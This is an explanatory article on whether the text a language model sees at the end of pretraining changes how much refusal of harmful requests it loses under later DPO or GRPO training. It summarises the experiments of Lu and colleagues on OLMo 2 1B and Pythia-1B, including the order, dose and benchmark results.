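# Path dependence in post-training: does the last pretraining data change how a model responds to later alignment?

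## What does it mean to say that post-training is path-dependent?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to give the answers that people or automatic checks prefer. Post-training is everything after the text-prediction stage. It is path-dependent if a model's response to further training depends on the order and content of its earlier training, and not only on how the model behaves when the further training begins. In that case, two models could do equally well on the same tests, go through identical further training, and end up behaving differently.

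Lu, Tang and Cavallaro made a specific version of the claim in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (July 2026). They trained copies of one small model on different text just before instruction training. The copies then scored about the same, but they diverged under the same later training. Judging that result requires some understanding of what each stage does to a model and which claim is at issue, since people use "path dependence" for several.

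### The stages of training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a passage of text. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but continues text and does not reliably answer questions.

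Many developers now add a phase called midtraining. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) define it as an intermediate phase that mixes ordinary pretraining text with more specialised material, such as code, mathematics or text in the form of instructions. If the phase includes no ordinary text, they call it continued pretraining. In both cases the model still predicts the next token, and only the data changes. The final window is the last stretch of such data before instruction training. In Lu and colleagues' main experiment, it was 500 million tokens from a single kind of source, so it counts as continued pretraining under Liu, Neubig and Xiong's definition.

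Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model trains on example prompts with good answers and learns to behave like an assistant, which includes answering the question, keeping to the requested format and declining certain requests. After SFT, developers usually use preference training, reinforcement learning, or one followed by the other. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI in *Olmo 3*, with amounts that show the relative size of the stages.

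| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount for the Olmo 3 "thinking" models |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected text, maths and code problems, instruction data | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 or 100 billion tokens, by model size |
| SFT | Prompts with worked answers | About 2.3 million examples |
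| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 200,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a checker or judge | About 105,000 prompts |

Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes this sequence for OLMo 2 1B, the one-billion-parameter model family that Lu and colleagues also used. SFT starts from the endpoint of midtraining, preference training from the final SFT model, and reinforcement learning from the final preference-trained model. Midtraining also carries over the optimizer's state from the previous stage, a running record of recent adjustments that helps set the size of the next ones.

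Apart from that sort of bookkeeping, earlier data can affect later training only through the weights. Two models with identical weights would respond in the same way to the same training, give or take chance, however different their histories. Path dependence is possible because models that behave alike can have different weights, and so can respond differently to the same later training. A model has a billion or more weights, and a great many settings of them will produce the same scores on a handful of tests.

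### Preference training and reinforcement learning

The most common form of preference training in open recipes is direct preference optimization (DPO). It needs a data set in which every item has a prompt and two answers, one of which human or AI raters preferred. Training then minimises this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

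Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the other answer. The weights being trained are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those weights gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model after SFT. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data set.

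At the first step the model and its frozen copy are the same, so both fractions equal 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. The bracket becomes $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the main experiment, the loss falls to about 0.626. A pair affects the weights most when the model still favours the wrong answer more than its frozen copy does, and its effect shrinks as the bracket grows. Because the loss depends only on the bracket, it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the other answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The formula doesn't directly constrain the model's behaviour on prompts outside the data set, which can shift as a by-product.

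Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker scores them, for instance 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's weight. It then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, with a limit on how much any one step can change. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the group provides no training signal.

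Developers vary the details. The original method also divides by the spread of scores within the group. Ettinger and colleagues dropped this step because it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. Lu and colleagues kept a penalty for straying from the SFT model's probabilities, but the Olmo 3 recipe leaves it out.

In GRPO, a model trains on answers it generates itself, so two models that behave slightly differently at the start will train on different answers from the first step. DPO on a ready-made data set uses the same pairs for every model. An effect of earlier training that also appears under DPO therefore needs an explanation other than differences in self-generated data.

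### Refusal as the thing to measure

To study path dependence, Lu and colleagues measured how often models refuse harmful requests. Refusal suits this purpose because SFT teaches it through a set of safety examples, which experimenters can keep identical across the models they compare. It is also easy to count over hundreds of prompts. Their detector counts an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain any of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot". The refusal rate is the share of prompts that receive such an answer.

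A phrase detector is crude, because a model can apologise and then comply. To check it, Lu and colleagues scored the same answers with WildGuard, which classifies answers by meaning instead of matching strings, and the two methods agreed on 97 to 99 per cent of them. A more serious limitation is that refusing is not the same as being safe, since a model that declined every request, including harmless ones, would have a perfect refusal rate. This matters less for studying path dependence than for a safety audit, because the aim is to see whether a shared update moves two models by different amounts.

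Refusal is also useful because even training unrelated to safety can easily weaken it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, though the drop was smaller than after training on openly harmful examples. *DataShield* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, models' internal activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones cleanly, but a measure of the tendency to comply had increased. This suggests that the models could still tell the two kinds of request apart but had become more willing to comply with the harmful ones.

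Such losses are common, but later training does not always cause them. The safety score of the 7B Olmo 3 thinking model rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after preference training and 70.7 at the end. The preference data for the thinking models included roughly 12,000 safety prompts among the 200,000, which may well have helped. By contrast, Lu and colleagues used preference pairs that favour helpful answers in one case and arithmetic in the other. Neither was aimed at safety, so any refusal the models lost was a side effect.

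The relevant measure is then refusal erosion, the refusal rate after SFT minus the refusal rate after the next training stage. The final refusal rate alone doesn't show whether that stage affected two models differently. Suppose models A and B end up refusing 60 and 72 harmful requests out of 100. If they refused 80 and 92 after SFT, each lost 20, and B ended higher only because it started higher. If both refused 86 after SFT, A lost 26 and B lost 14, so the same training affected them differently.

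### An argument from 2022

AI alignment researchers were already discussing path dependence online in 2022, and they defined it broadly as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. At one extreme, the structures a network learns early would survive to the end of training and determine what it becomes. At the other, late training would erase those structures, and every reasonable run would produce the same result. The researchers did not claim to know which extreme was closer to the truth, and they warned that the properties they had grouped under the term might vary independently.

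Some commenters doubted that training is very path-dependent. One expected essentially no path dependence in most current architectures, because people who repeat a training run keep getting much the same result. Another pointed out that induction heads, small circuits that let a model continue repeated patterns, form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes.

The reply to the first doubt used a toy example. A small network was trained with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps, and then without it. For at least 5,000 further steps, it kept a different solution from the one it reached when trained without the penalty throughout. The point was that a deliberate nudge could lead to a different outcome even if nearly all random starting points led to the same one. The sceptic accepted this as very probably true but declined to call it path dependence, because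 the path would make no difference in ordinary training.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about what "path-dependent" means. Replication is evidence that the same recipe, run again with a different random seed, gives a similar model. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when someone changes the recipe, for example by changing the last pretraining data. Variation between reruns still matters when comparing recipes, though. If reruns of one recipe differ a lot, a difference between two recipes may be due to chance, but if they hardly differ, even a small difference can be meaningful.

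Two other comments from the same discussion still hold up. One was that path dependence might be low for a model's overall loss but moderate to high for particular behaviours. The other was that path independence is very hard to prove, because two models would have to agree on practically all inputs and no benchmark covers nearly that many.

### Three claims under one name

"Path dependence" in post-training can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

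The most modest meaning of path dependence is that early data has effects that remain visible after post-training. Liu and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on web text, with code making up 20 per cent of the mix from about a tenth of the way through pretraining, and then fine-tuned it on Python. Its loss on held-out Python was 1.888, compared with 2.174 for a model pretrained only on general web text. Few people would find this surprising, and an ordinary test after fine-tuning can detect it. Most work on late pretraining in larger models concerns this kind of visible persistence.

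Another claim is that earlier training leaves an imprint, meaning a difference that is not visible in scores after SFT but emerges with later training. This is the central claim of Lu and colleagues, and the second version of the invented example above illustrates it. For the claim to hold, the models must match after SFT, within a stated margin and on tests that matter, and then separate under the same update by more than chance would produce. A difference already present after SFT would not count, however large it was at the end.

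The most ambitious claim is that the effect is permanent, so that no realistic amount of later training removes it. An effect can be decisive for the next stage of training and still disappear in the one after. The main experiment doesn't establish permanence, because Lu and colleagues measured what was left after SFT and just one further stage, either DPO or GRPO. One of their tests counts against permanence, at least for text seen earlier in pretraining. When web text followed the safety text, still before SFT, most of the protective effect disappeared.

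### Choosing a checkpoint by its scores

The claim about imprints would matter because of how developers choose which checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, to keep from a training run. For the Olmo 3 thinking models, Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT at several learning rates, chose the best candidates on a suite of benchmarks, tested them with informal "vibe-test" questions, and merged two checkpoints into one. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe from the same line of work, describes a similar practice one stage later. Reinforcement learning started from the best-scoring DPO models, and the final 8B checkpoint was the one that did best on a maths benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark.

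Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, describe the assumption behind this practice, which is that a model with better scores after SFT will also be better after reinforcement learning. They note that separate teams in industry are often responsible for the two stages, and each tries to improve its own scores. They tested the assumption on a Llama 3 8B model, using many variants of SFT followed by the same kind of reinforcement learning. Scores after SFT accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the final result, which makes them a useful but limited predictor.

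In some cases, the model that scores better after SFT does worse in reinforcement learning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares three SFT checkpoints of a 30B model as starting points for reinforcement learning. The checkpoint from epoch 16 solved more problems on the first attempt than the one from epoch 8, but it later collapsed during training. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the SFT method that scored best on one small Qwen model produced the worst model after reinforcement learning.

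In all of these cases the SFT differed, and usually the scores did too. A developer who ran the SFT knows what varied and can try the alternatives. An imprint from pretraining would be harder to detect, because the SFT and the scores are the same and the cause lies in data the developer may never have seen. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open work on reinforcement learning uses models whose pretraining or midtraining data is undisclosed. Their own team has some protection, since it tests candidate midtraining mixes partly by how well the resulting models respond to post-training. A team that downloads somebody else's base model must rely on its scores after SFT, and would discover an imprint only after running the next stage. For this reason, Lu and colleagues want developers to report what a model trained on last alongside its scores.

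## What happened when models differed only in their last pretraining data?

Models from different developers differ in size, architecture, data and much else, so it is hard to isolate a lasting effect of pretraining by comparing them. Lu and colleagues therefore took six copies of one partly trained model, finished pretraining each on a different kind of text, and then gave them all the same SFT and DPO. In their main result, the copy that finished on safety text refused slightly fewer harmful requests after SFT than the copy that finished on web text, but clearly more after DPO.

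### Six branches from one checkpoint

All six branches started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. That is a little over 1 per cent of the 4 trillion tokens used for the finished model, according to the Allen Institute's model page, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*. Few developers would build an assistant on such an undertrained model. Starting early meant that the final window of 500 million tokens equalled about 1 per cent of the tokens the model had seen, and earlier research had found that mixing in target data at around that rate could change the results of later fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues describe the set-up as a probe and don't recommend it as a way to pretrain a model. The early start also limits how far the result extends, since the effect faded when the same window came much later in pretraining.

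Other researchers could start from nearly the same point in training by using Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, which provides a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000, or about 78 billion tokens. These checkpoints come from a rerun, so they may perform slightly differently from the original.

| Branch | Text in the final window | Unique tokens available |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Web pages from the FineWeb-Edu collection | 16.7 billion |
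| Filtered web | Web pages from DCLM-baseline, a collection with a different quality filter | 635 million |
| Normative | Prose about how AI systems should behave, alignment discussion, preference feedback, surveys of people's values | 396 million, read 1.26 times |
| Safety | Harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, critiques and revisions | 219 million, read 2.3 times |
| Mathematics | Mathematical web pages from OpenWebMath | 440 million, read 1.14 times |
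| Synthetic education | Machine-written educational text from Cosmopedia | 1.05 billion |

The web branch is the baseline for the other five. The filtered-web branch tests whether a different selection of good web pages would have the same effect as safety text. The mathematics and synthetic-education branches test the same for specialised text unrelated to safety. The normative and safety branches both contain text about alignment. Much of the normative text discusses in general terms how an AI system should behave, whereas the safety text works through particular harmful requests.

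The half a billion tokens of safety text contained more than refusals. Lu and colleagues assembled it from data sets of safety preferences, toxic language, red teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful answers out of a model) and ethical judgements. To take an invented example, one document might describe a user who wants to get into a neighbour's email account, give a draft answer that begins to explain how, and then criticise the draft and suggest a better reply. During the final window, the model only learns to continue such documents, including the unsafe drafts.

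The models learned to refuse during SFT, which used the same 100,000 examples for every branch. DPO followed, on 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a data set of answers scored by AI raters. Every branch used the same pairs, settings and number of steps. Only the frozen reference model had to differ, because each branch used its own SFT checkpoint as the reference. All averages below are over three repetitions of SFT and the later training.

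### How much refusal the same update removed

For a benchmark $b$, let $R_b(\theta)$ be the share of its prompts that a model with weights $\theta$ refuses. Write $\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}$ for the weights of branch $c$ after SFT and $\theta_c^{\text{post}}$ for its weights after the next training stage. Refusal erosion is then

$$E_b(c) = R_b(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}) - R_b(\theta_c^{\text{post}})$$

and protection compares a branch's erosion with that of the web branch:

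$$P_b(c) = E_b(\text{web}) - E_b(c)$$

On average across three benchmarks of harmful requests, the web branch refused 89.5 per cent after SFT and 57.3 per cent after DPO, a loss of 32.2 points. The safety branch refused 88.2 per cent after SFT and 64.2 per cent after DPO, a loss of 24.0 points. The safety branch's protection is the difference between the two losses, 8.2 points.

Combining the two formulas shows that the final gap between two branches equals the starting gap plus the protection. The safety branch began 1.3 points behind and had 8.2 points of protection, so it finished 6.9 points ahead. With only one point of protection, it would still have lost less refusal than the web branch but would have finished behind.

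Because the safety branch started lower, a head start from SFT can't explain its higher final score. The two branches differed by about one point on instruction following and on the capability tests, the other measures a developer would normally check at this stage, and the safety branch was never ahead. So "matched" means within about one point for this pair, and within a few points on each measure across all six branches. A model this small scores close to guessing on some of the capability tests, so similar scores on those tests are weak evidence that the branches are equally capable.

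Even the safety branch lost more than a quarter of its refusal after training unrelated to safety. It was only partly protected: its loss was about three-quarters as large as the web branch's, and the gap varied considerably between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Web branch's erosion | Safety branch's erosion | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
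| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Mean of the three | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

AdvBench consists mostly of blunt harmful instructions, and BeaverTails covers a wide range of harmful questions. XSTest pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look similar, such as asking how to kill a person and how to kill a computer process. The experiment used only XSTest's unsafe prompts for this comparison.

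XSTest-unsafe is the smallest of the three sets, with 200 prompts against 520 in AdvBench, but the mean weights each benchmark equally, and XSTest-unsafe supplies about two-thirds of the total protection. The other two benchmarks average a little over 4 points. Part of the difference reflects how much refusal there was to lose. The web branch lost only 11.7 points on AdvBench, so protection there could hardly have reached the 16 points seen on XSTest-unsafe. The direction was the same on all three benchmarks, but the mean of 8.2 overstates the effect on plainly worded harmful requests.

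Because the safety text drew on BeaverTails data, 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts overlapped with text in the safety branch's final window, and 185 of those were exact matches. Lu and colleagues removed the overlapping prompts before computing the figures above. Only two prompts overlapped in AdvBench and three in XSTest-unsafe, too few for familiarity with the test questions to explain the gaps on those benchmarks.

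The keyword detector could also have distorted the gap, so Lu and colleagues generated new, longer answers and measured protection with both the keyword list and WildGuard. Protection on XSTest-unsafe was 13.2 points by keywords and 12.2 by WildGuard. On the cleaned BeaverTails prompts it was 5.6 and 4.9. On AdvBench it was only 3.1 by keywords and less than half that, 1.4, by WildGuard.

The reported mean under WildGuard is 8.2 points, which happens to equal the headline figure, but the two measure different things. The WildGuard mean covers five sets of prompts, including OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless or borderline requests. On the three benchmarks in the table, the mean is about 6.2 points under WildGuard and 7.3 under the keyword list, so the effect is still present with a better detector but somewhat smaller.

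### Was it the content, or the extra pretraining?

Every branch so far received an extra 500 million tokens. To measure the effect of this extra training, Lu and colleagues ran SFT and DPO directly on the 49-billion-token checkpoint. This model started with a similar refusal rate, 87.6 per cent, but lost 37.8 points, more than either the web branch or the safety branch.

Erosion was 5.6 points lower after continued training on ordinary web text, and a further 8.2 points lower when safety text replaced the web text. The main comparison uses the web branch as its baseline, which is the cautious choice because it excludes any benefit from longer training alone.

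Web text and safety text contributed different shares of the improvement on each benchmark, though. On AdvBench, the model with no final window lost 21.6 points, the web branch 11.7 and the safety branch 8.4, so most of the improvement came from further pretraining on web text. On XSTest-unsafe, the same three models lost 55.0, 51.9 and 35.7 points, so most of the improvement came with the safety text.

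The branches also differed in repetition. The safety corpus had only 219 million unique tokens, so the model went through it 2.3 times to fill the window, whereas the web branch saw mostly fresh text. Repeating the documents might have given them a more lasting effect on the weights, so another branch trained on the safety corpus just once. In a separate run of the experiment, this branch's erosion on AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest-unsafe was 7.9, 30.1 and 35.3 points, compared with 7.2, 28.0 and 35.7 for the full safety window and 11.8, 35.3 and 51.2 for the web branch. One pass gave most of the protection, even with less than half as many tokens in the final window, so repetition isn't the main cause, though it may have helped a little on BeaverTails.

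### Arithmetic, human votes and a second model

The DPO result may depend on the fact that UltraFeedback rewards helpful answers, because training a model to be more helpful could also directly make it more likely to comply with requests it ought to refuse. Lu and colleagues ran a cleaner test with arithmetic. They used GRPO to train the SFT checkpoints of the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 (for 84 and 126, it is 42). The reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

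Both branches started with near-zero accuracy on the arithmetic task and learned it about equally well, with the web branch reaching 59.4 per cent on held-out problems and the safety branch 58.7. The refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. The similar learning curves matter because a branch that had learned less arithmetic might have kept more of its refusals simply by changing less.

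The second arithmetic task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could reach 33 from 3, 7 and 12 with 3 × 7 + 12. The two branches were again almost equally accurate, at 40.0 and 39.8 per cent. The web branch again lost more refusal, but the gap varied more between repetitions than it had on greatest common divisors.

Lu and colleagues also repeated the DPO stage with different preference data: votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. They then repeated the whole web-and-safety comparison on Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, starting at about 50 billion tokens.

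| Model and further training | Web branch's erosion | Safety branch's erosion | Protection | Safety loss as a share of web loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 75% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO on Chatbot Arena | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 75% |
| OLMo 2 1B, GRPO on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 | 36% |
| OLMo 2 1B, GRPO on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 58% |
| Pythia-1B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 42% |

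The safety branch lost about three-quarters as much refusal as the web branch under either set of preferences (last column, calculated from the reported losses). The protection was only 2.3 points with the Chatbot Arena data, but training on that data removed much less refusal from both branches. The data set has about 20,000 usable comparisons, enough for roughly 160 steps of DPO, compared with 469 in the main run.

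Absolute refusal rates still matter to anyone who wants a model that refuses more. The safety branch started 1.3 points behind, so although it lost 2.3 points less during training on the Arena votes, it finished only one point ahead. The branches also finished close together when Lu and colleagues lowered the DPO learning rate on UltraFeedback from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Both lost less refusal than at the higher rate, and the safety branch still lost less than the other branch. Whether the safety branch finishes with a worthwhile advantage therefore depends on how much refusal the later training would otherwise remove.

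On Pythia the protection was larger and appeared on every benchmark. On AdvBench the safety branch lost nothing, while the web branch lost 10 points. This replication is weaker because its branches were less evenly matched at the start. After SFT the web branch refused 84.3 per cent and the safety branch 79.6, a gap of 4.7 points, mostly due to BeaverTails. That exceeds the main experiment's one-point margin, so Lu and colleagues treat the result as supporting evidence.

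The mismatch doesn't obviously favour the safety branch, which started with a lower refusal rate than the web branch and finished with a higher one, at 69.1 per cent against 59.0. The safety branch did have less refusal to lose, but it lost 13 per cent of its starting rate while the web branch lost 30 per cent, so the lower start explains very little of the difference. The Pythia run doesn't provide a second clean case of an imprint, because an ordinary test after SFT would already have distinguished the two branches.

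### Which kinds of text made a difference?

Pretraining on unfamiliar text before SFT was not enough by itself to protect refusal. Neither filtered web text nor mathematics gave any protection relative to the web branch. The normative branch did slightly better than the web branch on AdvBench and XSTest-unsafe but worse on BeaverTails, so there was roughly no difference overall.

The normative result counts against the explanation that the safety branch was slower to stop refusing simply because it had recently seen many refusal phrases. Lu and colleagues sampled 4,000 documents from each corpus, searched them for five families of keywords, and found that explicit refusal phrases were more common in the normative text than in the safety text. If familiarity with the phrases were enough, the normative branch should have retained its refusals at least as well as the safety branch did.

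The safety text stood out in these counts for its concentration of harmful situations and of language criticising unsafe answers. Lu and colleagues conjecture that refusal is harder to erode when a model has learned it together with reasons and criticism, but they acknowledge that keyword counts can't establish this. The corpora also differ in format, style and origin, any of which might matter. A sharper test would remove the critiques but keep the harmful scenarios, or attach the critiques to a harmless subject.

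The synthetic-education branch fits the conjecture less well, because it finished its pretraining on educational text with no safety content, yet it too kept more of its refusal than the web branch. The benefit was strong on XSTest-unsafe, smaller on BeaverTails and weak on AdvBench. After DPO, the safety branch had significantly higher overall refusal than the web, filtered-web, normative and mathematics branches, but its difference from the synthetic-education branch was not significant (p = 0.59).

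With only three repetitions per branch, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, so a p-value of 0.59 doesn't show that the two kinds of text work equally well. The safety branch also had the more consistent pattern across benchmarks. Still, the paper's abstract says the four branches other than web and safety gained "little or no protection", which is too strong a claim for synthetic education. The body of the paper reports a clear partial effect for that branch, which is closer to the evidence.

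This result supports the general claim about path dependence. Two very different final windows, educational text and safety text, changed how a model responded to the same DPO, so the effect isn't limited to one safety corpus. The result also weakens the simpler explanation that safety text protects refusal because it is about safety. Either safety content isn't necessary, or the two kinds of text protect refusal in different ways, and this experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. It is also unknown whether educational text would help in the GRPO and Pythia runs, which used only the web and safety branches.

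### What did the safety branch keep?

The evidence that the effect improves safety, as the word "protection" suggests, is much weaker than the evidence for the divergence itself.

OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals, has a Hard set of safe or borderline requests that models tend to refuse and a Toxic set of harmful ones. After DPO, the safety branch refused more than the web branch on both. In the run that tested the keyword detector, the safety branch's protection was 11.3 points on the Toxic set and 13.5 on the Hard set, and it was also larger on the Hard set when measured with WildGuard. "Protection" is a misleading word for the Hard set, since a developer would usually want DPO to reduce those refusals. DPO reduced them in the web branch, and the safety branch kept more of them. Lu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the safety branch kept a broad tendency to refuse and had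 not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

This cost may be avoidable. On Pythia, the web and safety branches refused nearly the same share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts after DPO (37.8 and 37.7 per cent), even though the safety branch refused about ten points more of the harmful prompts. The safety branch thus seems to have been better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is unclear why the same text had this effect on one small model and not the other, and it would take more than one replication to learn which result is typical.

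WildGuard can also judge whether an answer is harmful, separately from whether it is a refusal. By that measure, the web and safety branches showed at most a weak difference. A model can fail to refuse and still write something vague, evasive or useless, and a one-billion-parameter model this early in its training probably does so often. The extra refusals in the safety branch may therefore have replaced many answers that would have done no harm. This only slightly weakens the experiment's evidence that training history matters, but it considerably weakens the case for adding safety text to the end of pretraining.

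The safety branch was also slightly less capable, averaging 40.2 per cent after DPO on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, against 41.1 for the web branch. The largest difference was on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the safety branch scored 55.0 and the web branch 56.3. The 0.9-point gap in the averages was already there after SFT and hardly changed during DPO. The final window therefore did make one small difference to the post-SFT scores, but it was within the one-point margin and did not indicate that the two branches would later lose such different amounts of refusal.

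Besides refusal, Lu and colleagues tested the branches for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses, using questions about philosophy, politics and language research. The ranking of the branches changed depending on whether the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the agreeing answer, measured that probability in a chat format, or let the model write an answer. On questions about personality and values, the branches differed in no consistent direction.

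They conclude that the final window affected how easily refusal erodes but did not cause a general shift in values. It seems safer to conclude only that it affected refusal, and to leave open whether it affected other behaviours. If three ways of scoring the same trait disagree about the ranking, the probes may be too unreliable in a model this small to detect a modest effect.

### Reporting what a model trained on last

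Lu and colleagues ask developers to report what data a checkpoint was trained on last. They also suggest that the people who choose pretraining data should judge it partly by how it changes the model's response to later training, instead of treating pretraining and later training as independent.

Developers who know what the last data was can easily report it, and the experiment gives them a decent reason to. Someone who received the web and safety checkpoints with only their post-SFT scores would have had no reason to expect one to lose a third more refusal than the other. The recommendation doesn't depend on the safety branch being the better model, because a team that wants fewer needless refusals has as much reason to know about the last data as a team worried about harmful answers.

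Disclosure has limits, however, because a label such as "alignment text" would have covered both the normative and the safety corpora, which had different effects. Few people would have guessed from a description of the data that educational text would protect refusal better than prose about how AI should behave. A useful report would at least name the sources and give the size of the final window relative to the pretraining before it. Even then, it would be more useful for showing the next team that they need to test the checkpoint's response than for predicting that response. They could learn more from a short trial of the intended update. About 160 steps of DPO on the Chatbot Arena votes were enough to separate two branches that had looked the same after SFT.

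## Must the safety text come last, and how much of it is needed?

Asking developers to report what a model trained on last makes sense only if the last text matters more than similar text from a little earlier. Lu and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of two windows of text. They also varied the window size and the amount of pretraining before it. The order mattered a great deal, but the effect almost vanished when they used the same window on a fully trained checkpoint.

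### Reversing the order

In the order test, two branches started from the 49-billion-token checkpoint and trained on the same 500 million tokens of filtered web text and 500 million tokens of safety text, but in opposite orders. Both then went through identical SFT and DPO. Filtered web text suited the test because it had given no protection in the main experiment.

| Order of the two windows | AdvBench erosion | BeaverTails erosion | XSTest-unsafe erosion | Mean |
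|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web, then safety | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety, then filtered web | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |
| Difference | 10.1 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 15.0 |

Refusal fell 15 points less on average in the branch trained on the safety text last than in the branch trained on it earlier. This gap is larger than the 8.2 points between the web and safety branches. Exposure to safety text can't explain it, because the two orderings had the same amount. The gap also doesn't depend on the BeaverTails prompts that overlap with the safety text, since it is also large on the other two benchmarks, which have almost no overlap.

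It is harder to tell whether the safety text helped at all when web text followed it. The safety-first branch lost 35.9 points, slightly more than the web branch's 32.2 in the main experiment, so the protection seems to have disappeared. But the web branch was trained on half as much text, from a differently filtered collection. A branch trained on filtered web text in both windows would be a better baseline, and Lu and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report how often the two branches refused after SFT, so it is unclear whether a developer could have told them apart at that stage.

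Lu and colleagues conclude that the protective content "must come last", which goes slightly beyond what they tested. They compared only two positions, and 500 million tokens is a lot of web text to put after the safety text. A tenth as much might have done little harm. They also didn't try mixing the two kinds of text evenly through both windows, so that neither came last.

This result is in tension with the main one. The effect of the safety text survived SFT and was still visible after DPO, yet a single window of ordinary web text removed most or all of it. The simplest explanation is that the web window was a much larger intervention. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 7.45 × 10⁻⁵, nearly four times the rate in SFT and about 150 times the rate in DPO. The window was probably also longer than SFT. The paper gives no token count for SFT, but if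 the 100,000 examples averaged 500 tokens each, SFT covered about 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as the window.

If that explanation is right, the effect survives post-training largely because post-training is light, and a much longer SFT or reinforcement learning stage might remove it as well. Another possibility is that web text is particularly good at removing the effect because it resembles what the model was trained on before the safety text. Running the web window at the learning rate and length of SFT would help separate the two explanations.

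Either way, the effect can outlast SFT and part of the next stage, but not much more pretraining. This could matter in current recipes such as Olmo 3's, where a long-context stage follows midtraining. Safety text that appeared only in midtraining would not be the last text the model trained on. However, the long-context stage reuses some midtraining data, so it might include some of the safety text.

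### How large a window?

Lu and colleagues describe the size of the final window by its relative dose, which is the number of tokens in the window, $W$, divided by the number of pretraining tokens before it, $N$:

$$d = \frac{W}{N}$$

The dose in the main experiment was 1.02 per cent, with a 500-million-token window starting from the 49-billion-token checkpoint. Other runs lowered it either by starting the same-sized window from later checkpoints, at 504 billion and 4 trillion tokens, or by shrinking the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint.

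| Pretraining before the window | Final window | Relative dose | Mean protection, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 49 billion | 219 million (one pass, separate run) | 0.45% | 8.3 |
| 49 billion | 50 million | 0.102% | Clearly present |
| 49 billion | 5 million | 0.010% | Near zero |
| 504 billion | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 500 million | 0.0125% | About 0.5 |

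The first figure is 9.1 rather than 8.2 because the dose tests kept the BeaverTails prompts that overlap with the safety text. The second row, from the one-pass run, also works as a dose test and suggests that the benefit was levelling off before the window reached full size.

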